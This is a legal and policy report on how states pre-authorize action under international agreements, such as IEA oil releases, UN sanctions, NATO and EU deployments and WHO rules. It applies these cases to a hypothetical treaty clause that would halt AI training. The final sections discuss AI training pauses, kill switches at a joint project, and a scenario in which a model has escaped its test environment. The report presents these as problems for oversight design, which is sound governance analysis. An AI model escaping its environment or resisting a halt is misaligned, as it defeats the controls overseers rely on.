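The trigger depends on how much oil is missing, but in a working market a shortage mainly raises the price. Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA's Weakening System* explains that a buyer who loses one supplier bids for oil from another. The higher price then reduces consumption and draws in new supply, so a costly disruption may never cause a 7% shortfall in any one country. The article concludes that the IEA might never begin sharing oil if it stuck rigidly to its rules.

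Members built a looser system alongside the threshold instead of lowering it. In December 1981 the Governing Board agreed that members would consult each other in smaller disruptions. The United States voted for this but stated for the record that the decision did not commit anyone in advance to specific action. In July 1984 the Board adopted coordinated emergency response measures, which apply to disruptions of any size and consist mainly of releasing stocks together.

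US law reinforced the choice. Some lawyers had argued that the Board could order sharing after a loss of less than 7% by using its power to adopt other emergency measures unanimously. In 1982, Congress amended section 251 so that the president could not use it to make American companies comply with such an order. The Justice Department noted that the American representative could veto any such order anyway.

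Stock releases are also much easier to carry out than sharing, which requires a government to tell private companies to send their oil to foreign customers, perhaps while its own drivers are queuing for petrol. To release stocks, a government only has to sell oil it already owns or permit the sale of oil that others hold on its orders. The hard part, buying and storing the oil, is done years before the emergency. The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* lists the different arrangements: the United States has government stocks, Germany uses a separate agency, and Britain requires companies to hold them. In all three countries, the government must authorise the release.

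The IEA counts six collective actions of this kind: before the Gulf War in 1991, after Hurricane Katrina in 2005, during the Libyan civil war in 2011, twice after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and in March 2026. Paterson and Fleming report that scholars disagree over whether the earlier ones formally used the 1984 measures, because activating them is so hard to distinguish from coordinating informally. Governments released the oil without settling that question.

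### The 2026 Gulf crisis

The war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, was the system's hardest test. By 11 March, exports through the Strait of Hormuz had fallen below 10% of their pre-war level (IEA, 2026). That day, the IEA's 32 members unanimously agreed to release 400 million barrels. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the previous record was 182.7 million barrels, in 2022, and that Germany, Austria and Japan had already announced their own releases.

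Japan and South Korea bought most of their crude oil from the Gulf, so the loss may well have exceeded 7% for them. But the IEA describes its response as a sixth collective action and mentions no formal sharing. If members did not activate the 1974 trigger in this crisis, they seem unlikely to activate it in any other.

The decision took less than two weeks from the start of the war, but delivery was slow. The members had agreed on a total and left the timing to each country's circumstances. According to an IEA (2026) update a few days later, members in Asia and Oceania would start at once, and those in Europe and the Americas at the end of March. By 15 October the members had released about 330 million barrels, according to Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026). That is an average of 1.5 million barrels a day over seven months, compared with about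 20 million a day that had passed through the strait before the war.

By then, some members had released more than they promised, and others much less. Spain had released 3.7 million of its 11.5 million barrels, according to Dnews' *Ο ΔΟΕ επισπεύδει την αποδέσμευση αποθεμάτων πετρελαίου* (2026). The United States complained to the other members that their plans were too small to hold down fuel prices. On 15 October, the Board agreed to speed up the release of the remaining 100 million barrels, including more than 20 million barrels of diesel. France had proposed 50 million barrels each of diesel and crude.

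A firmer rule might have set a daily rate for each member, but the Board cannot easily impose one under the treaty. New obligations need unanimity, so a government that wanted to go slowly could block one. Still, the members delivered most of a record release under the flexible system, and the rigid system contributed only the stocks it had required them to build.

### Two statutes for UN sanctions

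Advance authorization is used most often for sanctions. Under Article 41 of the UN Charter, the Security Council can order members to cut trade, transport or financial links with a state or group. The United States in 1945 and Britain in 1946 passed short statutes that let the executive carry out such orders without new legislation.

Section 5 of the UN Participation Act, the economic counterpart to section 6 on troops, lets the president regulate or prohibit economic relations and communications "to the extent necessary" to carry out measures that the Security Council has called on the United States to apply. Wilful violation of his orders is a crime. Presidents used the section against Rhodesia, where a white minority government had declared independence from Britain, and later against Iraq, Libya and Yugoslavia, among others. They now usually cite the International Emergency Economic Powers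 Act as well, because it also covers sanctions that the Council has not ordered.

Section 5 has caused few constitutional disputes. It applies only after a Security Council decision, which the United States can veto, and the president can choose how to apply it. Its main failure came in 1971, when Congress passed the Byrd Amendment, which allowed American companies to import Rhodesian chrome in breach of the UN embargo. A federal appeals court held the following year that Congress could do this even though it violated the country's treaty obligations. The imports continued until Congress reversed itself in 1977.

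The British United Nations Act 1946 is looser. It allows the government to do whatever is "necessary or expedient" to carry out a Security Council decision through Orders in Council, which are laws that ministers draft and the monarch formally approves. Parliament does not have to vote on them. For decades governments used the Act mainly for embargoes on trade with particular countries. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, they used it to freeze the money of individuals, including people living in Britain.

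### What went wrong in Ahmed

The Treasury made two such orders in 2006. The terrorism order let it freeze the assets of anyone it had reasonable grounds to suspect of involvement in terrorism. The al-Qaida order automatically froze the assets of everyone on a list kept by a UN Security Council committee. Freezes under both orders had no time limit. People on the UN list could not learn why they were listed or challenge the listing before an independent judge.

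An automatic rule can apply even when the government that made it disagrees with the result. The UK Supreme Court's summary, *Her Majesty’s Treasury v Mohammed Jabar Ahmed and others (FC)* (2010), describes the first appeals the new court heard, in which five men challenged their treatment. One of them, Hani Youssef, was on the UN sanctions list at the request of a state the UN did not name. The British government's own order froze his assets even though the government thought he should not be on the list and was trying to have him removed.

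The court unanimously quashed the terrorism order because it went beyond what the Security Council had required. The Council had not set a standard of reasonable suspicion, so the Treasury could not claim that it was only carrying out the Council's decision. Ministers had added this severe rule themselves, and had avoided a parliamentary vote by using the 1946 Act.

The al-Qaida order was a harder case, because it did only what the UN resolutions demanded. The judges still quashed the provision that made the freeze automatic, by six votes to one. They applied the principle of legality, under which Parliament can authorize serious interference with fundamental rights only if it does so openly, not through general words in a statute. The history of the 1946 Act suggested that nobody had intended "necessary or expedient" to cover coercive measures against people in Britain who had no access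 to a court.

Lord Brown dissented on this point. He argued that the features the majority disliked followed inescapably from the Security Council's resolutions, and that an Act of Parliament carrying them out would have the same defects. He was right that the judgment did not make the UN procedure fairer. But the majority was deciding which British institution could accept that unfairness, and a vague statute from 1946 was poor evidence that Parliament had done so. The court observed that Australia and New Zealand had carried out the same UN duties through legislation that their parliaments had debated.

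The government then asked the UK Supreme Court to delay the effect of its ruling. In *Her Majesty's Treasury v Mohammed Jabar Ahmed and others*, the court refused to adopt a procedure "designed to obfuscate the effect" of the judgment. Parliament passed a temporary law on 10 February, two weeks after the original ruling, and a permanent one in December. A more detailed statute in 2018 gave ministers wide power to carry out UN sanctions, but it also lets people on the UN list ask the government to seek their removal and go to court if it refuses.

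### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, the Security Council ended most of its sanctions on Iran, but any of the main parties could bring them back by reporting serious non-performance, as happened in September 2025. The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, so a single government could restore the sanctions. As with the oil trigger, the measures took effect unless enough governments agreed to stop them.

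Britain, France and Germany made the report on 28 August. On 19 September, a resolution to continue sanctions relief won four of the nine votes it needed. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, New York time, and included an arms embargo, limits on nuclear and missile technology, and asset freezes.

When the Council's old resolutions applied again, the EU still had to adopt new legal acts before banks and exporters in Europe became liable under national law. It did so on 29 September, restoring both the UN measures and the EU's own sanctions, including a ban on importing Iranian oil. All 27 governments had to agree to the underlying foreign policy decision. Once in force, the EU regulations applied directly in Germany without a vote in the Bundestag, and German foreign trade law already made breaching such regulations a crime.

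Britain, no longer an EU member, used its 2018 statute to add 71 people and organisations to its Iran sanctions list on the same day. The United States had little to change, because it had restored its own sanctions in 2018 when it left the nuclear agreement.

The European process was fast because officials had a month's notice and could revive texts they had used before 2016. It also depended on political agreement. Russia and China called the procedure invalid and refused to recognise the reimposed sanctions. A trigger that one government can activate over others' objections is quick, but the objecting states may refuse to carry out the measures.

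### Hungary's constitutional exemption

Hungary has loosened its requirement for parliamentary approval of deployments more than any German government has been able to loosen the Bundestag's. Hungary had required a two-thirds vote in parliament to send its own soldiers abroad or let foreign forces use its territory. A constitutional amendment in 2003 exempted deployments based on a NATO decision, and another in 2006 exempted those based on an EU decision.

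The constitution of 2012 kept this arrangement in Article 47. Paragraph 2 generally requires two thirds of the members of parliament present to approve the use of Hungarian forces and the presence of foreign ones. Under paragraph 3, when the use of forces is based on an EU or NATO decision, the government decides instead. Paragraph 4 requires the government to report its decision to parliament without delay and inform the president at the same time.

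Hungary amended its constitution for practical reasons. It had joined NATO on 12 March 1999, twelve days before the alliance began bombing Yugoslavia, and parliament had to approve the use of Hungarian airspace very quickly. The two-thirds rule also gave the opposition a veto over obligations the country had accepted when it joined. NATO's planned Response Force, with its deadlines of a few days, made the problem more pressing. The amendment needed the votes of two thirds of all members, so opposition members had to help give up their own veto.

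Critics object that the exemption depends on who ordered a mission, regardless of how dangerous it is. Sending a handful of instructors on a purely national mission requires a two-thirds vote, while sending a combat brigade under NATO command does not. In 2023 the government had to ask parliament for permission to send up to 200 soldiers to Chad because neither NATO nor the EU had decided on that mission. Article 47 also sets no limit on the size, length or purpose of an exempt deployment, and the government informs parliament only after making its decision.

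The exemption transferred power from Hungary's parliament to its government, making it quicker for a willing government to send soldiers abroad. Supporters can rightly answer that NATO and the EU decide on military operations by consensus, so no Hungarian soldier goes abroad against the government's wishes, but this does not address parliament's loss of power. Foreign governments gained very little, since Hungary did not promise them troops and can still refuse to send any. In 2024, it let NATO set up a mission to coordinate aid for Ukraine on condition that no Hungarians took part.

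### Health rules that bind the silent

Under the International Health Regulations, a state can acquire new obligations without taking any action. The WHO's assembly of member states adopts the regulations, and the WHO's constitution makes them binding on every member that does not object in time. States had ten months from formal notice, until 19 July 2025, to reject the June 2024 amendments or enter reservations. The amendments took effect for the rest on 19 September 2025. A government that needed longer to adjust its domestic law could ask for up to another year.

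A country may still need domestic legislation to comply, and the German government submitted the amendments to the Bundestag as a bill. The United States had accepted the 2005 version of the regulations in December 2006 as an executive agreement, without a Senate vote. If the president had stayed silent in 2025, the country would have taken on new duties without a decision by either chamber of Congress.

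The 2024 amendments introduced a higher alert level, the pandemic emergency. The WHO's director-general declares it after hearing from an expert committee. It applies to a communicable disease that is spreading widely or is likely to, that threatens to overwhelm health systems and cause serious social or economic disruption, and that requires rapid coordinated action.

A WHO declaration of an international emergency obliges states to do little. They must undertake to cooperate and to support the WHO's response if asked, for instance by encouraging companies to make medicines available more fairly, but only as far as their own law and resources allow. The director-general's recommendations on travel and health measures are not binding. When the WHO declared the coronavirus outbreak an international emergency on 30 January 2020, it advised against travel restrictions, but the United States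 announced a ban on most travellers from China the next day.

Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. They argued that the new terms were vague, that the WHO was open to political influence, particularly from China, and that the changes would interfere with American sovereignty. Kennedy's department claimed that the WHO would be able to order global lockdowns, but the text does not support this, because the recommendations remain advice. Concerns about vague duties of cooperation and a procedure that treats silence as consent are more reasonable. But the United States avoided the amendments by sending a letter in time, which suggests that the safeguard works for a government that keeps track of the deadline. The United States left the WHO in January 2026.

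### What the working arrangements share

For stock releases, sanctions under section 5 and Hungarian deployments, a president, minister or cabinet issues the final order under a power that the legislature has already granted. Whoever issues the order can check the international decision, adapt it to local conditions and answer for it in parliament or court. British ministers gave up the chance to check when they made the al-Qaida freeze automatic, so they could not exempt a man they believed should not be on the list.

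In most of these cases, the government could also block the international decision. Hungary can block a NATO decision, the United States can veto a Security Council resolution, and any IEA member could have refused the 2026 release. The American drug law is an exception because it requires an official to act on a UN vote that the United States may lose. But it applies to one substance at a time and leaves the official some choice of controls.

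Preparation mattered as much as the decision. The IEA's members already had oil in storage, and the EU had old regulations to revive. When an action affects private people, the legislature also needs to have specified it beforehand. Section 251 specifies the companies, the product and how long the rule lasts. The British Act of 1946 specified none of these, which was tolerable for trade embargoes but failed once ministers used the Act against individuals.

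These successes are a biased sample, because governments activate flexible arrangements mainly when they already want to act. Six stock releases in 35 years are weak evidence of what members would do if the IEA asked for oil they preferred to keep, and Spain's slow deliveries in 2026 hint that some might delay. The 7% trigger was meant for that situation, but members avoided testing it.

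## Can an advance authorization be withdrawn, and who can enforce it?

A legislature can nearly always withdraw an advance authorization, because neither Congress nor the Bundestag can bind its successors. Withdrawal ends the government's authority to act under domestic law, but the treaty still binds the state under international law. The Bundestag can recall soldiers by a simple vote, while Congress usually needs a new law, which the president may veto. German opposition parties can take a government to court for ignoring the legislature's rights, but members of Congress usually cannot.

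### Why a later law prevails

Both countries let a later statute override an earlier one, because elections would matter less if a parliament could make its decisions permanent. They apply the same rule to most treaties.

Under the last-in-time rule in American law, a later statute prevails over an earlier treaty if the two conflict. In *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888), New York merchants claimed that a treaty with the Dominican Republic let them import sugar free of duty. The Supreme Court read the treaty differently, but added that the tariff law would prevail in any conflict because Congress had passed it after the treaty. A new Congress could repeal a halt statute in the same way, just as Congress overrode the UN embargo on Rhodesian chrome in 1971. Congress would have to make its intention clear, because courts try to reconcile a statute with a treaty where the wording allows it.

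The Federal Constitutional Court (2015) confirmed the German rule in a tax case. A 1985 treaty with Turkey exempted income earned by working there from German tax. In 2003 the German legislature made the exemption depend on proof that Turkey had taxed the income or waived its right to do so. A married couple without this proof had to pay German tax on the husband's Turkish earnings. The Federal Finance Court, which heard their appeal, thought the new law was unconstitutional because it broke the treaty.

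The constitutional judges upheld the law. A treaty normally has the same rank as the statute that approved it, so a later statute can override it. They reasoned that power in a democracy is temporary, and that a parliament able to bind its successors would make its own political views permanent. They added that the Bundestag has no power to end Germany's participation in a treaty by giving notice. If approving a treaty bound the Bundestag, it would lose the power to legislate on that subject for as long as the government kept the treaty in force.

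Judge Doris König dissented. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Treaty overrides by national statutory law are permissible under the Constitution* (2016), she considered this view, which dates from 1957, outdated in a world of many treaties. She wanted the legislature to weigh how urgent its new law was, whom it would hurt and whether Germany could leave the treaty lawfully instead. Germany did leave lawfully, ending the treaty with Turkey in 2010 and agreeing a new one in 2011. Her test is not the law, but it would give the other members of an AI treaty more security.

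The German rule has exceptions for EU law and customary international law, which take precedence over German statutes. The Basic Law also lets Germany transfer sovereign powers to other international organisations and give their decisions precedence. A later Bundestag would find it harder to override an AI project whose decisions had that precedence. A treaty that only obliges Germany to order a halt probably would not qualify.

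### What the state still owes

A statute that overrides a treaty puts the state in breach of it. According to the German judges, the other members can respond to a minor breach by demanding performance or compensation, or by leaving the treaty by the normal route. If the breach is material, meaning that it violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, the Vienna Convention also allows them to suspend or terminate the treaty. The same rules apply to a breach by the United States.

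These remedies work better for a funding trigger than for a halt trigger. If Congress cancelled its appropriation after a full call under Clause B, the United States would still owe €1.6 billion, and the others could withhold some benefit of membership until it paid. But if American companies kept training after a certification, the others would gain little by suspending their own duty to stop, because that would allow even more training. Clause A would need a different penalty, such as the loss of voting rights that the ESM uses.

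Leaving the treaty does not cancel obligations that arose during membership. A treaty can also require notice of withdrawal, as NATO's does for one year, and its duties continue during that period. A government that disliked a certification therefore could not lawfully avoid the halt by announcing its withdrawal the same day.

### How the Bundestag recalls troops

Section 8 of Germany's Parliamentary Participation Act (*Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz*, 2005) lets the Bundestag revoke its consent to an armed deployment. A majority of the votes cast is enough, and neither the government nor the Bundesrat has to agree. The Act does not require the Bundestag to give reasons.

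The Bundestag has apparently never used this power. The chancellor normally has a majority there, and members who have lost faith in a mission can instead refuse to extend it, since each government request must state a planned duration. If the government asks for an extension, the Act avoids an abrupt end by treating the deployment as approved until two sitting days after members receive the request.

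Section 8 covers only soldiers, so the Bundestag would have to pass a new statute to end a standing payment or withdraw a power to halt AI training. The Bundesrat can delay such a statute and, on some subjects, block it.

### Why Congress cannot keep a veto

Congress used to write provisions similar to section 8. By 1983, nearly 200 of them let one or both chambers, or sometimes a committee, cancel an executive decision by resolution. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

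Jagdish Rai Chadha had overstayed his student visa, but an immigration judge let him remain, using a power that Congress had delegated to the Attorney General. The House of Representatives then reversed the decision for Chadha and five other people by passing a resolution without a recorded vote. The Supreme Court held 7–2 that the House could not do this, because a resolution that changes the legal rights of people outside Congress is legislation and must pass both chambers and be presented to the president. Two weeks later the Court applied the same rule to a legislative veto that required the agreement of both chambers.

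Justice Byron White objected in his dissent that Congress now had to choose between writing impossibly detailed laws and giving up control over whatever it delegated. He was right about the loss of control, because a president who wants to keep a power can veto a bill that takes it back. Overriding the veto requires two thirds of each chamber, so 34 senators can preserve an authorization that all the other senators want to end.

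The recent vote on Iran illustrates the problem. Both chambers of Congress passed a war powers resolution in June 2026. The White House said it had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026), but its sponsor, Gregory Meeks, insisted that it was binding, according to East Idaho News' *US Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over war in Iran* (2026).

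In *Chadha*, the Court struck out only the veto and left the Attorney General's power in place. If a halt statute let the Secretary of Commerce order halts and let the House cancel them, a court would probably remove the House's veto and keep the Secretary's power, so Congress would have delegated more than it had been willing to.

### Sunset dates

Congress can instead put an end date in the original law. The authority then lapses unless Congress renews it, and the president has no bill to veto. The NATO Shield Act, a bill introduced by two House members in September 2026, would use this method to limit the president. *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill* (Raufoglu, 2026) reports that any step towards leaving NATO would end after 30 days unless Congress approved it.

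For Clause A, Congress might limit each halt to 90 days and let the whole power expire after five years. But the danger might last longer than 90 days, and either chamber could then end the halt by failing to extend it. In the Senate, 41 members could block an extension with a filibuster. The United States would be in breach if the treaty still required the halt. Congress could reduce this risk by guaranteeing a quick vote without a filibuster, and the negotiators could write the same 90-day limit into the treaty. A funding statute could also have an end date, but the government could not recover money already in escrow unless the trust terms allowed its return.

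| Advance authorization | How to withdraw it | Who can prevent the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| German deployment | Bundestag resolution | A majority of the Bundestag |
| German halt or funding law | New statute | A majority of the Bundestag, and sometimes the Bundesrat |
| US halt or funding law | New statute | Either chamber, or the president with one third of either chamber |
| US law with a sunset date | Congress lets it expire | Only a new law that extends it |

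### Can a president leave a treaty alone?

A president who wants to escape a trigger may find it simpler to leave the treaty. On 7 January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would withdraw from more than 60 international organisations and agreements, including the UN climate convention, which the Senate approved unanimously in 1992. Nevitt and Patel (2026) conclude in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* that the withdrawal will probably stand, because Congress has not forbidden it and judges avoid the question.

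The Constitution specifies how the United States makes a treaty but not how it leaves one. The Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) traces how practice has changed since the nineteenth century, when Congress or the Senate usually authorized an exit or approved it afterwards. President William McKinley ended part of a treaty with Switzerland on his own in 1899, and by the late twentieth century it had become normal for presidents to act alone.

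Supporters of a president's power to withdraw from treaties alone argue that the country must speak with one voice abroad. They compare leaving a treaty to dismissing a senior official, which the president can often do alone even though the appointment required the Senate's consent. Opponents answer that treaties, like statutes, are the supreme law of the land, and no president can repeal a statute alone. Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser, proposes a "mirror image" rule, under which leaving a treaty would need as much approval from the legislature as joining it.

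Most scholars take the middle position that the president may withdraw from a treaty if international law permits it and Congress has not prohibited it. In 2020 the Justice Department went further and claimed that Congress may not place any limits on the president's power to withdraw. It was defending Trump's decision to leave the Open Skies Treaty, which covers observation flights, without giving Congress the 120 days' notice that a statute required. The claim is hard to accept because the executive branch had apparently never made it before in public, and presidents had regularly followed instructions from Congress to end treaties.

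### The NATO statute

In section 1250A of the defence act it passed in 2023, Congress rejected the Justice Department's claim. Under that section, a president who wants to suspend or end US membership of NATO first needs either an act of Congress or the consent of two thirds of the senators present. The section also bars spending on an unauthorized withdrawal and requires 180 days' notice to Congress. Marco Rubio, then a senator and now Trump's secretary of state, was one of its two main authors.

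Trump said in April 2026 that he was "absolutely" considering leaving NATO, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NATO Is Marking Its Seventy-Seventh Anniversary. Will It Be Its Last?* (2026). The United States had not left by early November, when IBTimes UK's *NATO Fears Trump Could Turn Against European Allies if Republicans Lose Congress* quoted Montenegro's defence minister on the subject.

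If a president tried to withdraw from NATO after Congress had forbidden it, a court would probably start from Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the 1952 steel seizure case. Jackson wrote that a president's power is strongest when Congress has authorized his action and weakest when Congress has forbidden it. A president who acts against Congress's will wins only if the Constitution gives him exclusive control of the subject. The Supreme Court accepted such a claim in 2015, when it struck down a law on how passports describe Jerusalem because only the president may recognize foreign states, but it stressed that its ruling was narrow. A president's case on NATO would be weaker because the Constitution expressly gives the Senate a part in making treaties.

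### How a lawsuit would run

In July 2026, legal scholars, former government lawyers and litigators met congressional staff to plan a case against withdrawal from NATO. They thought the hardest problem would be finding someone entitled to sue. A plaintiff in a US federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Brookings' *Envisioning the Legal Fight over NATO Withdrawal* (2026) lists the best candidates:

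- Americans whom NATO employs directly, perhaps fewer than 100 people;
- defence companies with NATO contracts, though they have little appetite for suing the government;
- the state of Virginia, because a university and a city there appear to hold contracts with a NATO command.

Timing would also be a problem, because a judge might call the case premature before the president gives notice and moot once the year's notice has run out. The participants preferred to ask for a declaration that the United States had never validly left, rather than an order against the president. NATO's council could then cite the judgment and treat the withdrawal as void under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention. The World Health Organization has similarly argued that the US withdrawal from it is invalid because a US statute makes exit conditional on paying outstanding dues.

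Winning in court might still change little, because the North Atlantic Treaty requires few positive acts. A president could obey the judgment and still block exercises or leave key posts empty. An AI treaty would be easier to enforce in one respect, because the project would probably have many American employees and contractors who could be harmed. But Clause A allows only 24 hours for action, so a president could defeat it by doing nothing for a week.

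### Why members of Congress usually lose

The leading precedent is *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). President Jimmy Carter had announced that he would end the defence treaty with Taiwan, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A trial judge ruled for them, but an appeals court reversed. The Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without hearing oral argument. Four justices called the dispute a political question, which the Constitution leaves to the president and Congress. Justice Lewis Powell thought the case had come too early, because Congress as a body had not yet opposed Carter. If it had, he wrote, the Court would have had a duty to decide.

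The NATO statute provides the formal opposition from Congress that was missing in 1979. In 2012, in an earlier round of the Jerusalem passport case, the Supreme Court held that deciding whether a statute is constitutional is ordinary work for judges. For both reasons, a court would find it harder to dismiss a NATO case as political.

Standing remains the greater obstacle. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that six members of Congress lacked standing to challenge a law letting the president cancel individual items of spending, because the injury they claimed belonged to Congress as a whole. A year later, the Court struck down the law in a suit brought by New York City and others who had lost money because of it.

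A whole chamber has a better chance of establishing standing. The D.C. Circuit allowed the House to sue over border wall spending that Congress had not approved, and the NATO statute, section 1250A, contains a spending ban. The House could authorize such a suit by simple resolution, which the president cannot veto. An early version of section 1250A provided a procedure for suits by either chamber, but negotiators dropped it to save the rest of the provision. A halt or funding statute should include such a procedure, although a court could still find that the chamber had no standing.

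NIAC Action, an Iranian-American advocacy group, sued Trump over the Iran war in September 2026 (Gardenswartz, 2026, *Iranian-American group sues Trump, claiming Iran war is unconstitutional without Congressional approval*). Like any private plaintiff, the group will have to show an injury of its own. Curtis Bradley, a law professor and former State Department lawyer, argued in Brookings' *Congress's Control Over Treaty Exit* that political and legislative tools are likely to work better than lawsuits.

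### Why German opposition parties can win

The Basic Law expressly provides for *Organstreit* proceedings, which members of the Bundestag used to challenge the nine-member committee. A parliamentary group can bring them even when the majority does not want to. The group must show only that the government may have violated or endangered the Bundestag's rights, not that anyone lost money or a job. It normally has six months to file.

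The FDP won its case over the AWACS flights in this way. The Greens won another in June 2012 because the government had not properly informed the Bundestag about two European agreements it was negotiating, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Successful applications in Organstreit proceedings regarding the “ESM/Euro Plus Pact”* (2012). But applicants lost in 2016 over the European Central Bank's plan to buy government bonds, according to the Court's *Constitutional complaints and Organstreit proceedings against the OMT programme* (2016).

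Opposition parties need this remedy because a chancellor normally depends on a majority in the Bundestag, and that majority has little reason to sue its own government. The drafters of the US Constitution expected Congress to defend itself by refusing money, laws and appointments. US judges cite these powers when they decline to intervene. But the powers work poorly when the president's party controls a chamber or the president ignores spending laws.

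The German remedy also has limits. A judgment often comes years later, and it declares that the government broke the constitution but does not undo the deployment. The Bundestag also cannot force the government to stay in a treaty, because the executive decides whether to end one. German judges are most useful before ratification, when they can still insist on changes, as they did with the ESM.

Neither the US nor the German system gives the other treaty members much help if a government refuses to act. If the US government ignored a certification and let training continue, few Americans could show the personal injury needed to sue. In Germany, a parliamentary group could challenge the government in court for bypassing the Bundestag, but not for failing its treaty partners.

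## Could a joint body's finding lawfully halt AI training?

A joint body's finding could lawfully halt training at the body's own site, because its members would have agreed to that in the founding treaty. It could not currently stop training at a private company in Germany or the United States, because neither country has a statute giving such a finding legal effect. Both could probably pass one, as long as a national authority issues the order to halt. No court has ruled on a clause like Clause A, the halt trigger in the hypothetical AI treaty, so any view of its validity is an inference from cases about other emergencies, such as pandemics and dangerous mines.

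### Who decided on the pauses of 2026

AI companies decided on the training pauses of 2026 themselves. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from data, by at least six weeks. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), no safety incident caused the delay, smaller research runs continued, and Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its security by January. No authority ordered the delay, and none could stop the company from ending it early. Amodei wrote that only law can ensure wide compliance, but he called a full pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reported.

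The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, created no power to halt training. The law firm Arnold & Porter's briefing *What’s In A Name?* (2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits. The government has since begun to set deadlines. Its Super Intelligence task force met the companies on 3 December, according to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the companies have until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor who found a danger would still depend on the company to stop training.

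The government has more influence over the release of models than over their training. *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that an executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) described the arrangement as voluntary and said the government had no authority to approve or block a launch. By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) was calling the system de facto licensing, under a framework the government had not published. Even if companies now treat approval as necessary, a review before release comes after most of the training.

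### What the draft agreements ask of national law

Published drafts of a halt agreement specify what states must achieve but give little detail on how. Under Article I of Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, each party "prohibits and prevents all such development within their borders and jurisdictions". Article IV sets compute limits and obliges each party "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed them. A technical body may also order a pause in a training run, or in a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals worrying abilities or behaviour.

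A state that ratified these articles without passing a statute would have to prevent training runs that none of its officials had the power to stop. The Chemical Weapons Convention addresses this problem more openly in Article VII, which requires each member to adopt the necessary measures "in accordance with its constitutional processes", including criminal penalties for private persons. A similar article in an AI treaty would at least make clear to legislatures that they need to pass laws before the treaty takes effect.

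The draft by Scher and colleagues also lets the technical body's director-general change the compute thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approves it. This allows quick action under political control, but it makes national law harder to write. If an American statute punished training above the agreement's current threshold, the director-general could change what US criminal law covers for a month, which would invite a nondelegation challenge. A statute that fixed the number itself would be constitutionally safer but could put the United States in breach whenever the threshold changed.

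The campaign group PauseAI (2024) proposes a treaty under which an international agency would approve large training runs. It argues that individual countries, especially the United States, can and should pause now, but it does not specify which national law would enforce the agency's refusals. Until a legislature passed such a law, a German or American company could ignore the agency without breaking any law.

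### Switching off the project's own computers

At the project's own site, the director can order the stop as head of the organisation that runs the computers. The founding treaty gives the panel and the director their powers. A host agreement, the treaty between an international organisation and the state where it is located, normally protects the premises from searches and the organisation from lawsuits. Employment contracts oblige the staff to follow the director's instructions.

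Contractors are a more likely source of trouble. A private company that trains models for the project may claim that a halt breaches its contract, and in the United States the project might not be immune from that claim. The Supreme Court held in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019) that, under the general statute, international organisations have only the same immunity as foreign governments, which does not cover commercial activities. Members could avoid the problem by granting wider immunity in the treaty and stating in every contract that a certification suspends the work. The contract should also state what the contractor earns during a halt, since a company losing money every day has a reason to dispute the certification.

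The host state could also interfere physically, because it controls the police and the electricity supply. A US government that wanted training to continue might take over the data centre under emergency powers. That would break the host agreement, but the other members could do little about it within 24 hours. Forethought's plan guards against this with kill switches that the leaders of all founding members can use. A treaty could also authorize the engineer on duty to stop the run if the director does not act within a few hours.

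A court is unlikely to order a halt if the treaty does not provide for one. In 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a complaint from a German woman who wanted the government to work towards stopping experiments at CERN, which she feared might create black holes that would destroy the earth. The court held that she had to give a coherent account of how the harm would occur, however large the feared disaster.

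### Stopping a private developer in Germany

Article 12 of the Basic Law protects the freedom to choose and practise an occupation, and companies established in Germany can rely on it. Any regulation of how people practise an occupation must be made by or under a statute and be proportionate. A short halt would probably count as such regulation, but for a company that only trains large models, a long halt would look more like exclusion from its occupation. Since a 1958 ruling on pharmacies, the Court has allowed the state to exclude people from an occupation for reasons they cannot influence only to avert demonstrable or highly probable serious dangers to an exceptionally important public interest. A model that helps people build biological weapons would probably meet that test, but research that outpaces testing is a less concrete danger and might not.

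Clause A also halts every developer's training when perhaps only one company's model has escaped. A Bavarian developer could argue that halting its run is unnecessary because its model has never left its test environment. The government could reply that models built in similar ways may share the same fault, and that companies elsewhere would not stop if their competitors could carry on. A German court would probably accept this reasoning for a few weeks, but would expect better evidence each time the halt was extended.

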